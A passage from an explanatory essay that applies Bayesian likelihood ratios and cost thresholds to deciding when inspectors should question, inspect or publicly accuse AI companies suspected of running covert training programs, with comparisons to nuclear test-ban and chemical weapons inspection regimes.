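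An employee then tells inspectors that the chips are training an agent to run whole departments without approval. Payroll and computer records confirm that she worked on those chips, and inspectors find the log she described. If 15% of covert programs and 0.5% of permitted developers would produce a report this good, its ratio is 30. The odds are now

1/199 × 20 × 30 = 600/199

which is about 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

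Among 1,000 such companies, 5 would have covert programs. Three of those 5 and about 30 compliant companies would have the unexplained chip-hours. On average, 0.45 companies with covert programs and 0.15 compliant companies would have both the chip-hours and a confirmed report.

Multiplying the ratios again assumes the signals are independent, which they might not be. A lawful classified contract could leave chip-hours unexplained and also lead an employee to make a sincere but mistaken report. Suppose such a report were three times as likely at compliant companies with unexplained chip-hours as at compliant companies in general. Its ratio would then fall from 30 to 10, and the probability from 75% to 50%. The inspectors should therefore ask a cleared official about contracts before they combine the two signals. They should also find out whether the employee knew about the audit, since questions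 from auditors can start rumours.

Analysts can test a set of ratios for this kind of overlap. Turing noticed that the expected ratio against a true hypothesis is exactly 1. If analysts calculate a combined ratio for each of many companies that inspectors have cleared, counting absent signals too, the ratios should therefore average about 1. In the first section, the three signals that always occurred together each had a ratio of 1.5 when present and 0.25 when absent. Wrongly multiplying them would give compliant companies an average of 0.6 × 1.5³ + 0.4 × 0.25³, or about 2.0, which would reveal the error. The test needs a large sample when a signal is rare, because one company in thousands may account for much of the average.

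The prior odds are also uncertain. The AI Futures Project says in *additional research for plan a* that many of its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. The next table therefore varies the prior odds by a factor of about 20 and includes a version of the case with weaker evidence.

| Prior odds | Three alarming signals | Chip-hours (ratio 20) | Chip-hours and report (20 × 30) | Weaker versions of both (5 × 10) |
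|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | 2.8% | 29% | 92% | 51% |
| 1 to 199 | 0.7% | 9% | 75% | 20% |
| 1 to 999 | 0.1% | 2% | 38% | 5% |

The three alarming signals make little difference in any row. The other results vary a lot. The ratio of 20 for the chip-hours is near the top of its range in the ranked table, which is 2 to 23, and the range for the confirmed report is 5 to 125. With prior odds of 1 to 199, the lowest ratios for these two signals would together give a probability of 5%, and the highest would give 94%.

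Better records and re-runs of the declared work would narrow this range.

### What each probability justifies

How probable a covert program must be before inspectors act depends on the cost of each mistake. Let C be the harm done by taking a step against an innocent company, and L the loss that the same step would avert if the company were guilty. The step is worth taking when the probability is above

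C / (C + L)

The losses in this table are illustrative. For a public accusation, L is fairly small because it covers only what inspectors would gain by accusing the company now instead of inspecting it first.

| Step | C : L | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the company a question | 1 : 500 | 0.2% |
| Request an inspection | 1 : 20 | 5% |
| Accuse the company publicly | 10 : 1 | 91% |

Given these costs, the prior probability of 0.5% is enough to justify questioning a company, so inspectors can question every company. A routine questionnaire would also avoid alerting a covert program that anyone suspects it. The three alarming signals don't justify going beyond questions.

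The unexplained chip-hours imply a 9% chance that the company is running a covert program. The company is probably innocent, but that chance is high enough to justify an inspection. Inspectors who waited for a confirmed insider report would inspect far fewer innocent companies, but they would find only 9% of covert programs. If they inspected every company with unexplained chip-hours, they would find up to 60%. If the prior odds were 1 to 999, the same chip-hours would imply only a 2% chance, and asking more questions would be a better next step than an inspection.

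At a 75% probability of a covert program, inspectors should act quickly, preserve the records and tell the company privately what they suspect. A public accusation would be premature, because one in four companies with this evidence would be innocent. A false accusation could ruin an innocent company and make others less willing to cooperate. Waiting a week for an inspection would do much less harm, unless the program was about to release its agent.

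Inspection results also change the probability that a company has a covert program. Suppose inspectors confirm 80% of covert programs and wrongly report one at 1% of compliant companies. If the probability was 75% before the inspection, finding a program would raise it to over 99%, enough for an accusation. Finding nothing would lower it to 38%, still enough for a second inspection by a different team. If the probability was 9% before the inspection, finding a program would raise it to 89%, just short of the threshold for an accusation, and finding nothing would lower it to 2%.

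Someone who thinks a covert program could cause a catastrophe may want every threshold close to zero. That risk is a good reason to inspect more companies but a much weaker reason to accuse them, because inspectors can find the program in time without declaring anyone guilty.

Governments may not agree on how many inspections to allow. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they didn't set either number. Both were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The negotiations failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. At seven inspections a year, it would take almost five years to visit the 33 companies with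 unexplained chip-hours.

Daley also explains why a government might resist inspections even if it had nothing to hide. Inspectors who check a training run may learn how a laboratory organises its most valuable work or how quickly a country can mobilise its chips. He wants monitoring that reveals compliance and as little else as possible. Such monitoring would lower C, the cost of inspecting an innocent company. Halving C would lower the threshold from about 5% to 2.4%, and a ratio of 5 for the chip-hours would then just justify an inspection at prior odds of 1 to 199.

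Scher and colleagues call challenge inspections a critical part of their proposed agreement. One party can demand such an inspection when it suspects another. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives states the right to inspect any facility in any member state at short notice, and the inspected state cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no state has ever used this right. If states regard a request as an accusation, they will probably wait until they are close to the 91% threshold before making one. Daley cautions that a regime gives no warning if it discovers a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. Regular inspections, including some at randomly chosen companies, would make it easier to request a challenge inspection at 9%.
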